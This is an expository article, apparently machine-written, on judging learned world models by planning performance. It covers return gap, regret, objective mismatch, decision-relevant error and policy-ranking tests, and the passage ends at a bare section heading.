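# Judging world models by planning performance and by the gap between imagined and real return

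## World models, planners and the two returns

A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of an agent's actions. The agent may be a robot arm, a simulated walker or a video game character. The model may predict images, physical quantities such as positions and speeds, or compact numerical codes that a neural network computes from images. Some models also predict rewards. Engineers want such models because real-world experiments are slow, wear out machines and sometimes cause accidents, whereas trying out actions in a model takes only computing time. It is therefore natural to judge a model by how well it helps an agent choose actions. One criterion is the return (the total reward) that the agent actually earns with plans made in the model or policies trained in it. The other is the gap between that return and the one the model predicted.

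Planning tests don't suit every system called a world model. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow sense of the term from a broad one. In the narrow sense, a world model predicts the effects of intervention, meaning what would happen if the agent took particular actions and how good the result would be. In the broad sense, any model that generates future states counts, including video generators that nobody uses for control. Planning requires the narrow kind because a planner has to compare actions.

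### States, actions, rewards and returns

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which runs in discrete steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, a description of everything that affects the future. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, a number that scores what just happened. The environment then moves to a new state according to a transition rule, which may involve chance. Real agents can seldom observe the state directly. A robot, for example, must act on its history of observations, such as camera frames and sensor readings.

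A policy, written π, is a rule that chooses an action from what the agent observes. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, so unlike a policy, it cannot react to surprises along the way. The length of a plan, H, is the planning horizon.

The return of one run is the sum of its rewards. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, at each step:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This sum, called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter, and it can be much larger than H.

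In these terms, a world model stands in for the transition rule, and sometimes for the reward function too. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers often write the reward function themselves, so the transitions are the main thing left to learn. This can be done with ordinary supervised learning. A policy collects records of state, action and next state, and an optimizer adjusts the model until the average squared difference between predicted and recorded next states is small over these records. Actions that the policy rarely took therefore contribute little to the average.

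### Planning at decision time and training in imagination

An agent can use a world model in two main ways, decision-time planning and background planning, which Alver and Precup (2022) discuss in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In decision-time planning, the agent tries out candidate action sequences in the model before it acts, then executes the one with the best predicted outcome. In background planning, a learning algorithm runs a policy inside the model ahead of time and uses the imagined results to improve the policy.

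In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) gave an early demonstration of background planning on a physical machine, a cart on a track with a freely swinging pole. They fitted a model to a little data, optimized the policy inside the model, ran the policy on the cart for one trial, added the new data and repeated. The policy could swing the pole up and balance it after a total of 17.5 seconds of real experience. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy for a shooting game entirely inside a learned model and moved it to the actual game. Current systems often learn the reward function as well. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a learned dynamics model generates the trajectories, a learned reward model scores them, and the policy updates never query the true environment.

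For a tester, the practical difference between a policy trained in imagination and a decision-time planner is when each uses the model. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that the policy runs without the model after training, whereas the planner needs it at test time. Model errors therefore affect the policy only during training, but their effects remain in it afterwards. They can affect the planner in every search, but each search also starts from a new observation. Some methods combine the two approaches. In *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026), the planner starts each search from actions that a trained policy proposes.

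### One round of the cross-entropy method

Planners cannot try every action sequence, so they have to search. A common choice is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones and samples new ones around them.

For example, a robot might have to choose a single push between −1 and 1. CEM starts from a bell curve with mean 0 and a wide spread, and draws six candidates: −0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The world model predicts their returns as 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 7. CEM keeps the best two candidates, 0.6 and 0.8, called the elites, and fits a new bell curve to them, with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1. The next round draws its candidates mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. After a few rounds, nearly all samples lie close together and the search stops.

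Real applications do the same thing to whole sequences at once. With H steps and d motors there are H × d numbers to choose, and each has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the version of Cai and colleagues, one round runs as follows:

1. Draw N sequences u = μ + σε, where ε is standard random noise, and clip each number to the permitted range.
2. Run every sequence through the model and record its predicted cost. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so low is good.)
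3. Keep the K sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Set μ to the mean of those K sequences and σ to their standard deviation, but never below a fixed minimum.

The model's scores thus determine where the search looks next in each round and which plan it finally returns. If the model scores some poor sequences too favourably, they enter the elite set, sampling shifts towards them, and good sequences may never be sampled. Cai and colleagues call it ranking error when the model gives better scores to sequences that do worse in the environment. They contrast this with search error, where the search misses a sequence that the model would have scored better. More computation can fix search error but not ranking error.

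Versions of CEM differ in what they return. Cai and colleagues return the best candidate found in any round, while *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for world-model research, returns the mean of the final distribution. The search may never have scored that mean, so computing its imagined return requires one more run through the model. Budgets also differ. The table includes these papers and one further example, *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026).

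| Setting | Candidates per round | Elites | Rounds | Horizon | Model rollouts per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, tests from saved simulator states | 256 | 32 | 4 | 15 steps | 1,024 |
| Maes and colleagues, block-pushing task | 300 | 30 | 30 | 5 steps (25 in the environment) | 9,000 |
| *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* | 300 | 10 | 15 | 3 steps | 4,500 |

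A single decision can thus depend on the best of several thousand predictions. The score on such a test always measures the model together with a stated planner and budget.

### One cycle of replanning

An agent usually observes, searches H steps ahead, and executes only the first part of the plan before observing and searching again. Engineers call this model-predictive control, or replanning. According to Maes and colleagues, agents replan because errors accumulate with the length of the rollout when a model takes its own predictions as input, and a new observation resets them.

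How much of the plan the agent executes varies a good deal. In their control experiments Cai and colleagues execute only the first action of each plan before searching again. Maes and colleagues execute all five planned steps, which amount to 25 steps in the environment because each planned step bundles five actions. Both are closed-loop tests in the sense that chosen actions run in the environment and their results feed the next decision. (Some authors, Yu and colleagues among them, also use "closed loop" for a policy that acts on the model's own predictions, with no contact with reality. It pays to check which is meant.)

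Replanning makes it harder to compare predicted and real returns. In the control experiments of Cai and colleagues, an episode has 500 decisions and therefore 500 plans, each with its own prediction and each abandoned after one action. No single prediction corresponds to the return of the whole episode. A like-for-like comparison requires executing one plan in full from its original starting point and comparing the real cost with the predicted cost. Cai and colleagues did this in a separate experiment by restoring a saved simulator state for every candidate plan.

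Short horizons bring a further difficulty. A planner that looks three steps ahead would ignore everything later, so many systems add a learned estimate of the reward still to come. The score of a plan is then

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + γ³Q̂,

where the hats mark predictions and Q̂ is the estimated value of all that follows. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, the three predicted steps make up about 3% of the total and the estimate Q̂ supplies the other 97%. A wrong forecast from such a planner may have little to do with the predicted dynamics.

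### Return gap, regret and policy lift

The real return J(π) of a policy π is the expected total of discounted rewards when π acts in the real environment. The imagined return Ĵ(π) is the same total when π acts in the world model and the rewards are the predicted ones. Both definitions also apply to a plan. Most experiments use a trusted simulator as the "real" environment and check the learned model against it.

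Now let π be the policy or plan that optimization under the model produced, π⋆ the best one available, and π₀ a stated baseline. Three quantities follow, all of which Yu and colleagues define in their proposal for testing world models:

- Return gap = Ĵ(π) − J(π). It is positive when the prediction was too high. Yu and colleagues call it the exploitability gap.
- Regret = J(π⋆) − J(π). It is the real return lost by not making the best choice.
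- Policy lift = J(π) − J(π₀). It is the real return gained over the baseline by using the model.

Regret and lift each compare two real returns, while the gap compares a real return with an imagined one. Regret often can't be computed exactly, because nobody knows π⋆ outside small problems, so a strong reference policy has to replace it. Lift is easier to compute, but it means little unless the reader knows the baseline, which could be the policy that collected the data or a simple hand-written controller.

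### Three routes

To illustrate these quantities, suppose a robot can reach its goal by three routes. The model is exactly right about the first two routes but badly wrong about the third, which makes up only 2% of its training data.

| Route | Real return | Imagined return | Error | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 0 | 98% together with the second |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 0 | |
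| Third | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2% |

Weighted by the data, the average error is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, which is small relative to returns between 5 and 8. But the planner compares the predicted returns of 8, 6 and 10 and picks the third route, which is the worst of the three. The return gap is 10 − 5 = 5 and the regret is 8 − 5 = 3. If the robot took the second route before it had a model, the policy lift is 5 − 6 = −1, so the robot would have done better without the model.

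The gap can be zero when the regret is not, and vice versa. Suppose another model predicts 12, 10 and 9, which is 4 too high on every route. Its average error is forty times larger, but the robot still takes the first route, which is the best one, so the gap is 4 and the regret is zero. A model that predicts 4, 6 and 5 is wrong only about the first route, which it underestimates by 4. The robot takes the second route and earns the predicted 6, so the gap is zero, but the regret is 2 because the first route would have earned 8.

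One identity covers all three cases:

Regret = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the model underrates the best choice. The middle bracket cannot be positive if the search found the option with the highest imagined return, so a positive value indicates search error. The last bracket is the return gap. The sum is 0 − 2 + 5 = 3 for the original model and 4 − 2 + 0 = 2 for the model that underrates the first route. A tester who measures only the return gap will miss the second model's error, because the robot never tries the route that the model underrates.

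### From "model bias" to "model exploitation"

This worry predates its present name. In 1996 Jeff Schneider of Carnegie Mellon University (*Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*) fitted a model to 50 data points from a simulated cart with a balanced pole, and computed the best policy assuming the model was correct. The policy worked from a starting distance of 12 units but failed from further out, because the best path under the model strayed far from the data. ("Exploiting" in the title refers to making good use of uncertainty estimates.) By 2011 robot learning had a term, "model bias", for the assumption that a learned model resembles the real environment closely enough. Deisenroth and Rasmussen used the term, citing three papers from 1997 for it, and observed that predictions away from the data are essentially arbitrary but come with full confidence.

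Researchers took up the language of exploitation in 2018. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018), Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues reported that learned policies often exploit regions where the model has little training data, and Ha and Schmidhuber called their model "exploitable" by the controller. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the phrase "model exploitation" to Ha and Schmidhuber and to *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), and formally defines the idea in terms of reversed preferences between policies. The earlier term, "model bias", places the fault in the model and in the trust people put in it, while "model exploitation" also points to the optimizer, which steers towards whatever errors raise the predicted return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, applies the phrase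 to both trained policies and planned action sequences.

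## Why low prediction error does not guarantee good plans

As in the three-route example, a trained model with a smaller average error can lead to worse choices than one with a larger error. Researchers call the cause objective mismatch: training adjusts the model to predict recorded transitions, but the planner uses it to find a high return. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in automated vehicles. Engineers usually develop the module that forecasts traffic separately from the one that steers, and a module that passes its own test may still fail once they connect the two.

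Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and made the first systematic measurements of it. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole (a simulated cart balancing a pole) and 2,400 of half cheetah (a simulated two-legged runner). A CEM planner with replanning then used each model for ten trials. They measured accuracy on three kinds of data by log-likelihood, which is high when the model assigns high probability to the next states that actually occurred. They then correlated the log-likelihood with the real reward. A correlation of 1 would mean that better accuracy always brought proportionally better control.

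| Data used to measure accuracy | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by an expert controller | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs by the planner itself | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Accuracy is at best a moderate guide here, and how useful it is depends heavily on the data behind it. The 0.07 is partly due to some early half cheetah runs failing in a way the runner can't recover from, which splits the results into two clusters. In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that an accurate model can control poorly, but not that ordinary training often produces such models.

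### Recorded data and the planner's own path

Prediction error is an average over the recorded states and actions, but a planner's search can reach states and actions outside them. Lambert and colleagues contrast this with classical system identification, in which engineers design experiments to cover the full range of states and actions before fitting a model. A learning agent gathers data while pursuing one goal, so most of its data lie on the way to that goal. For example, their cartpole models were trained on runs in which the cart was supposed to stay near position 0. When the planner used these models to hold the cart elsewhere, performance dropped in areas the training data covered less well.

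Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, found a similar pattern in LeWorldModel, the image-based model of Maes and colleagues. Their main task was PushT, in which the agent pushes a block to match a goal image. They divided the workspace into 64 cells and counted how often the block appeared in each cell in the training data. The planner succeeded 80% of the time from starts in sparsely covered cells and 100% of the time from starts in the best-covered cells. The model's error in the block's position was also larger where data were sparse. In a longer evaluation, the difference in success was 18 percentage points, with a wide 95% interval of 2 to 39.

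Planning can fail because a model misses a single event, even when its average error is low. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained one network on 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. Its average error was small on every variable. But the variable for "carrying the key" has to exceed 0.5 for the door to open, and at the moment of pickup the network predicted 0.19. No imagined plan could get through the door, so in every episode the agent wandered on the near side until time ran out. Other models with the same total error succeeded 97% of the time.

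### Errors on things that don't matter

Average prediction error also counts all errors equally, whether or not any decision depends on them. The state in this grid world has twelve numbers, six of which matter for the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent carries the key and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions such as a colour and a wandering object.

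Wang and colleagues made 48 artificial models by adding noise to the true transition rule. They set the noise separately for the relevant and irrelevant variables to vary where the error falls. The same planner used each model, scoring all 256 sequences of four moves and replanning after every move.

| Model | Total error | Error on relevant variables | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule, no added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
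| Noise on irrelevant variables | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Heavy noise on irrelevant variables | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

Two models whose total errors differ by less than 1% are thus 60 percentage points apart in success, and a model with twelve times their error plans perfectly well. (Even the true rule has some error, because one distraction moves at random.)

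The third column is what they call decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE). If ŝⱼ is the predicted and sⱼ the real value of variable j, then

DRPE = average of Σⱼ wⱼ(ŝⱼ − sⱼ)²

over many starting states and ten predicted steps. The weights wⱼ add up to 1 and are zero for irrelevant variables. Equal weights on all twelve variables give the total error instead. Across 55 models, the 48 artificial ones and seven trained networks, the rank correlation with planning success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE. (A value of −1 would mean that sorting the models by error sorts them exactly by success.)

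That second figure is strong largely because of the experiment's design. The planner reads only the relevant variables, so noise on the others could not have affected it. Neither measure worked among the seven trained networks, where both had a rank correlation of +0.43 when it should have been negative. The network trained to predict only the relevant variables had the lowest DRPE, 0.011, but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its predictions drifted away from its training data once it had to predict from its own earlier predictions. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that total error can mislead, and by how much, but it doesn't show that DRPE can rank trained models.

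Which prediction errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the grid world, the colour determines which of two cells is the goal and which is a hazard that ends the episode. Wang and colleagues compared a model whose colour predictions were noisy with one whose predictions of another distraction were noisy. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new task, the model with noisy colour predictions dropped to 82% and the other stayed at 97%, although the colour-noise model had slightly lower total error (0.310 against 0.333), so no single accuracy figure could have matched the results on both tasks. Researchers similarly disagree about whether visual-quality scores for video models are informative about control performance.

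### Value equivalence

If some errors are harmless, a model might be wrong about much of the world and still support perfect decisions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Many planning methods use a value function v, which assigns to each state an estimate of the return still to come. For a policy π, they improve the estimate by repeating an update (the Bellman update):

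new v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E denotes the average over chance and the policy's choice of action. The model enters only through this average. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions if they produce the same update for every policy and every function in those sets.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, worth 10, or state B, worth 0. Its expected value is 5. A model that always predicts a third state C, worth 5, never predicts the next state correctly but still gives the correct expected value. This agreement depends on the value function. If C were worth 3 and A and B kept their values, the model would give 3, while the correct value would still be 5.

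Adding policies and value functions therefore rules out more models, and Grimm and colleagues prove that eventually only the true model remains. For example, with ten states and four actions, a transition rule has 360 free numbers. Requiring correct updates for four independent policies and five independent value functions leaves at most 200 of them free, and requiring them for ten independent value functions leaves none.

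Grimm and colleagues also prove that training for likelihood, the usual method, can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one. Maximizing likelihood leads to a compromise across all the details of the next state, so a small network uses capacity on details that no value depends on. In tests on three simple tasks (moving between four rooms, a catching game and cartpole), models trained for value equivalence mostly led to better policies than models trained for likelihood. In the first two tasks, the advantage was largest when the models were most restricted. Grimm and colleagues suggest that the same principle explains the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, describes the benefit as the ability to ignore parts of the environment unrelated to the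 task.

A model's accuracy can depend on the set of policies chosen for training. It may give correct values for those policies but wrong ones for a policy that the planner has just found. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of MuZero in which Jinke He and others found that its model was accurate on the trajectories it was trained on but performed poorly on unfamiliar policies.

### Comparing alternative actions

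A recording contains only one action from each state, while a planner has to compare many actions from the same state. The outcomes of those actions can differ only slightly, so a model can have low prediction error and still miss the differences. *AD-WM* (2026) describes the extreme case, a predictor that ignores the action and outputs the current state. Its error is tiny if little changes from one step to the next, but it gives every action sequence the same score, so the planner cannot choose between them.

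A block sits at the 50 cm mark on a ruler, and three possible pushes would leave it at 49, 50 or 51 cm. A model that predicts 50 for every push is never off by more than 1 cm, but it is useless for choosing between them. Another model predicts 59, 60 and 61, each 10 cm too high. If the goal is at 100, this model ranks the pushes correctly. If the goal is at 55, it ranks them backwards, because 59 is the closest prediction to the goal while 51 is the closest real outcome. An error shared by all the actions can therefore preserve their ranking or reverse it, depending on the goal.

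Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated these two kinds of error in models that predict compact codes computed from images. They restored a simulator to the same state again and again, executed 300 different action sequences from it, and compared the predicted codes with the codes of the images that really resulted. The mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

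- Centre error is the error in the average outcome of all the candidates, like the shared 10 cm above.
- Response error is the error in how each candidate's outcome differs from that average.

The experiment covered four families of models on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task. Centre error was larger than response error in 14 of the 16 combinations. The researchers then used the true outcomes, which no real planner would have, to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the response error gave a better ranking by physical distance to the goal, and a better top 30, than correcting only the centre error, even though it left more total error. Someone trying to reduce the total error in those cases would have corrected the wrong part. But in a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, in which the researchers executed the chosen actions, correcting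 the centre error worked better on two tasks.

Training on squared error can make a model underestimate the effects of actions. If the model is unsure how an action will change the outcome, it can lower its squared error by predicting a smaller change. After further training on PushT, the predicted differences between the outcomes of different actions at 20 model steps shrank from 71% of their true size to 25%, and their direction did not clearly improve.

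### Locating the failure

Testers can use the same set-up to find which part of a system loses the correct order. Min and colleagues ranked the candidates by how close their predicted codes were to the code of the goal image, then again using the codes of the images that actually resulted. They compared both rankings with the real physical distances.

If the planner ranks the candidates poorly even when it uses the real images, the problem is in the representation, meaning the codes or the way the planner measures distance between them. If it ranks them well with real images but poorly with predicted ones, the problem is in the predicted dynamics. If both rankings are good and the agent still fails, the problem must be in how the planner turns scores into decisions.

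For LeWorldModel on PushT, the rank correlation with physical distance was 0.19 for predicted outcomes and 0.63 for real ones. On Reacher, where a jointed arm has to reach a target position, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.98, respectively. In both tasks, the codes contained much of the order, but prediction lost it. On Cube, a task of moving a block in three dimensions, both correlations were close to zero, and four other families of models did no better, so a better predictor wouldn't help there. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) reports a training method that improved the ranking by code distance on three tasks, but on Cube the ranking by physical distance got slightly worse.

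The model that predicts the codes also determines what they are, so prediction becomes trivial if the encoder gives nearly every image the same code. Min and colleagues caused this collapse by removing the part of LeWorldModel's training that keeps the codes spread out. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, and success fell on every task.

It is still unclear whether world models that respond more accurately to actions lead to better control. Min and colleagues did 72 training runs with six objectives and tested three of them with a closed-loop planner. On Reacher, one of the three cut the response error by 8.4% compared with ordinary training of the same length, while success changed by −2.3 points (interval −8.1 to +3.5). The intervals for the other tasks also included zero. The tests were too noisy to rule out a gain or a loss of several points.

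### What prediction error is still good for

Prediction error can still expose a model that is too poor to use, as another experiment by Cheung and He illustrates. They continued training LeWorldModel on PushT in three runs with different random seeds, each lasting five epochs (passes through the data), and tested every checkpoint. Each model scales its codes differently, so they measured the error in physical units. To do this, they trained a separate network to read positions from the codes of real images, then applied it unchanged to the predicted codes.

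| Epoch | One-step error, compared with the start | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 90.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% |
| 2 | −36.8% | 93.6% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% |
| 4 | −39.3% | 94.7% |
| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% |

Prediction error and planning success both improved in the first epoch. After that, error kept falling but success stayed flat. Over the fifteen checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Including the starting model makes it −0.88, but that is entirely due to the improvement in the first epoch. Success from sparsely covered starts levelled off below 90%, so the task had not simply become too easy.

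The near-zero correlation does not rule out a modest relationship, because the fifteen checkpoints cover only a 15% range of error and a test with 50 trajectories cannot resolve differences below about 4 to 7 points. Results from other tasks are consistent with it, though. On TwoRoom, a navigation task, further training cut the error by 93%, but success fell by 0.7 points. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three checkpoints on that task and found that one-step error ranked them correctly for nearby goals but not for distant ones.

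Prediction error can also show whether a model responds to actions, since substituting a wrong action would not raise the error of a model that ignored them. When Cheung and He replaced the true action with one from a different moment, the error rose 29-fold on PushT but only about twofold on Cube.

A suitably weighted error can predict planning success better, provided the tester knows which variables to weight. In the grid world, Wang and colleagues found that simply listing the relevant variables worked as well as giving them exact weights. Omitting relevant variables did no harm, but only because the artificial models had similar noise on all six. Adding one irrelevant variable, the colour, weakened the rank correlation between error and success among the 48 artificial models from −0.98 to −0.45.

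They also tried to estimate the weights from data, as anyone without such a list would have to. They learned a value function from a trained model and measured how much its output changed when they altered each variable. Between 39% and 42% of the resulting weight fell on irrelevant variables, and the weighted error predicted success no better than the total error. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to data near an expert's trajectory, which helped the planner when data were scarce. Their method has a similar limitation, because it requires knowing a near-optimal trajectory in advance, which is usually what the planner is supposed to find.

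Wang and colleagues recommend that testers who lack this knowledge report the error of each variable separately and measure it at the events that determine whether the task succeeds, such as picking up the key.

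## Testing whether the model ranks fixed policies correctly

Prediction error is a weak guide to planning, so testers need other evidence, and how much depends on the model's intended use. A company choosing the best of eight finished robot policies needs a model that ranks them correctly, but training a ninth policy inside the model requires more than a correct ranking. In their June 2026 proposal, Yu and colleagues ask developers to declare the intended use before anyone tests the model.

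### Declaring the use and choosing the evidence

The declaration covers the family of tasks, the class of policies, the form of the actions (such as joint commands or gripper positions), the horizon, and the use, which may be prediction, policy evaluation, planning, policy optimization, generating training data or learning representations. Yu and colleagues surveyed the recent literature and found that papers often support a claim about one use with evidence about another. For example, a paper may measure how realistic the generated videos look but present the model as a tool for evaluating policies.

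They sort the possible evidence into eight levels.

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0, visual plausibility | Does the output look like real video? | Image-quality scores, human preference |
| L1, logged-future prediction | Does it match recorded outcomes? | Prediction error |
| L2, semantic alignment | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | Ratings by a vision-language model |
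| L3, physical plausibility | Does it respect physics and geometry? | Checks of contact, depth and object permanence |
| L4, action controllability | Does a different action cause the right change? | Several actions tried from one state |
| L5, outcome fidelity | Does it predict reward or success correctly? | Reward accuracy, calibration |
| L6, policy ranking | Does it agree with reality about which policies are better? | Correlation, ranking accuracy |
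| L7, planning utility | Does using it improve decisions? | Policy lift, regret, return gap |

Levels L0 to L3 concern output quality, while L5 to L7 concern decisions. L4 is often the first level that tests the effect of actions. A model doesn't have to pass the levels in order, so one that predicts compact codes may do poorly at L0 and still plan well. Yu and colleagues therefore advise against averaging all the levels into one score. If a leaderboard needs a single number, they suggest pass/fail gates at L4, L5 and L6, so that a model that fails any of them scores zero, however good its videos look.

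The choice of policies matters as much as the choice of level. They propose four sets:

- **Data-collecting policies** generated the model's training data.
- **Anchor policies** are fixed and range from weak to strong.
- **Shifted policies** lead to states and actions that are rarer in the training data.
- **Optimized policies** come from optimization inside the model under test.

Yu and colleagues limit these demands to models meant for control, and they answer three further objections. The first is that visual quality may go along with good control. They accept it as a proxy only where someone has checked the relationship. The second is that only the finished system's success matters. They reply that this may be enough for choosing between two systems, but it doesn't show whether the world model, the reward model or the data filtering produced the gain. The third is that full testing is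 impractical on real robots, because nobody can return a robot and its surroundings to exactly the same state. They concede this and offer their protocol as separate modules. Fixed-policy tests, at L6, avoid much of the problem because they compare success rates, which requires only similar starting scenes.

### Running the test

1. Choose the policies, the tasks and the starting scenes, and keep those scenes out of the model's training data.
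2. Run every policy in the real environment and record its success rate.
3. Run every policy in the model, starting from the first real image of each scene. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next images, and the policy chooses its next action from those.
4. Judge the generated episodes by the same criterion as the real ones. The judge may be a person or a vision-language model, which answers questions about images.
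5. Compare the two lists of success rates.

If a successful episode earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, the success rate is the average undiscounted return. Step 3 is a harder test of the model than replaying recorded actions, because an error in one predicted image can change the policy's next action.

Three measures are common for step 5. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and R̂ᵢ the predicted one, with means R̄ and R̂̄. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points (Rᵢ, R̂ᵢ) lie to a straight line:

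r = Σᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)(R̂ᵢ − R̂̄) / √[Σᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σᵢ(R̂ᵢ − R̂̄)²]

Pearson's r is unaffected by a constant shift or change of scale, so a model that halves every success rate still has r = 1. Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of policy pairs that the model puts in the right order. Yu and colleagues' formula counts a predicted tie as an error.

The third measure is mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, the tester finds the worst violation among the policies that the model orders wrongly relative to it, then averages these worst violations over all policies. Papers differ on how to measure a violation. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) and *SimFoundry* (2026), a paper on generating simulated scenes for robots, use the difference in real success between the two policies, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. Yu and colleagues instead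 count how many places the better policy stands below the worse one in the model's ranking.

The two versions of MMRV can give very different values for the same error. Suppose a model ranks five policies correctly except for swapping two whose real success rates are 70% and 71%. The MMRV is 0.004 in success rates and 0.2 in ranks. The success-rate version runs from 0 to 1 and counts the violation for both policies in a pair. The rank version counts it only for the better policy and can reach (n − 1)/2 for n policies, or 2 here. Readers need to check which definition each paper uses before comparing MMRV values.

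### A high correlation with the wrong winner

Suppose a tester runs five policies and gets these results.

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Real rank | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| B | 10% | 15% | 4 | 4 |
| C | 60% | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| D | 70% | 65% | 2 | 2 |
| E | 85% | 60% | 1 | 3 |

The model reverses the order of the three good policies, so a developer who trusted it would deploy C instead of E and lose 25 percentage points of real success. The Pearson correlation is −0.99 among C, D and E alone, but 0.93 across all five policies, because A and B are far worse than the others both in reality and in the model.

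The other measures are more informative. The model orders seven of the ten pairs correctly, for a pairwise accuracy of 0.70. In success rates, the worst violations for A to E are 0, 0, 25, 15 and 25 points, so the MMRV is 0.13. In ranks, they are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the MMRV is 0.6. The regret of the model's top choice, here 25 points, measures how much is lost by choosing the policy the model ranks first. None of the other numbers gives this loss directly, and the regret takes only one line to report.

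The ranking from real trials is uncertain too. According to NVIDIA, a policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 rollouts has a 95% confidence interval from 80.5% to 95.9%, and narrowing that to about 2 points either way takes 1,030 rollouts. If each policy in the example had 70 real trials, the 10-point difference between C and D would have a standard error of about 8 points, so the apparent misranking of that pair could be due to chance.

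Real trials take a lot of human work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of it for 2,500 trials. Simulated trials need computing time instead, which is easier to get. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports simulating the evaluation episodes of RoboArena, a real-robot leaderboard, for eight policies in 100 GPU hours. The simulated results had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard, and the correlation improved as the number of trials increased.

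### The Veo test

Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy for a two-armed robot. Their world model was the video generator Veo 2, which they trained further on robot data to predict four camera views from a sequence of robot poses. The main test had five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

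The researchers report that the model ranked the policies accurately and that its predicted success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones. But the predicted rates were lower than the real ones. The model could therefore help a developer choose between policies, but the developer could not use its raw predictions to judge whether the chosen policy was reliable enough to use.

The researchers also tested scenes unlike the training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, then recreated the scenes with real props. For the policy that was strongest in the main test, the model correctly predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more, and the new object the most. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV, in success rates, was 0.06. These figures measure how well the model ranked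 scene changes for one policy, not how well it ranked policies. When the researchers compared five policies under each change, predicted and real results agreed strongly for the cloths and toys. Agreement was harder to judge for new objects because all the policies did badly, so they differed little. Including these scenes, the study used more than 1,600 real trials.

Contact with small objects remained difficult. In one generated video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

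### WorldGym

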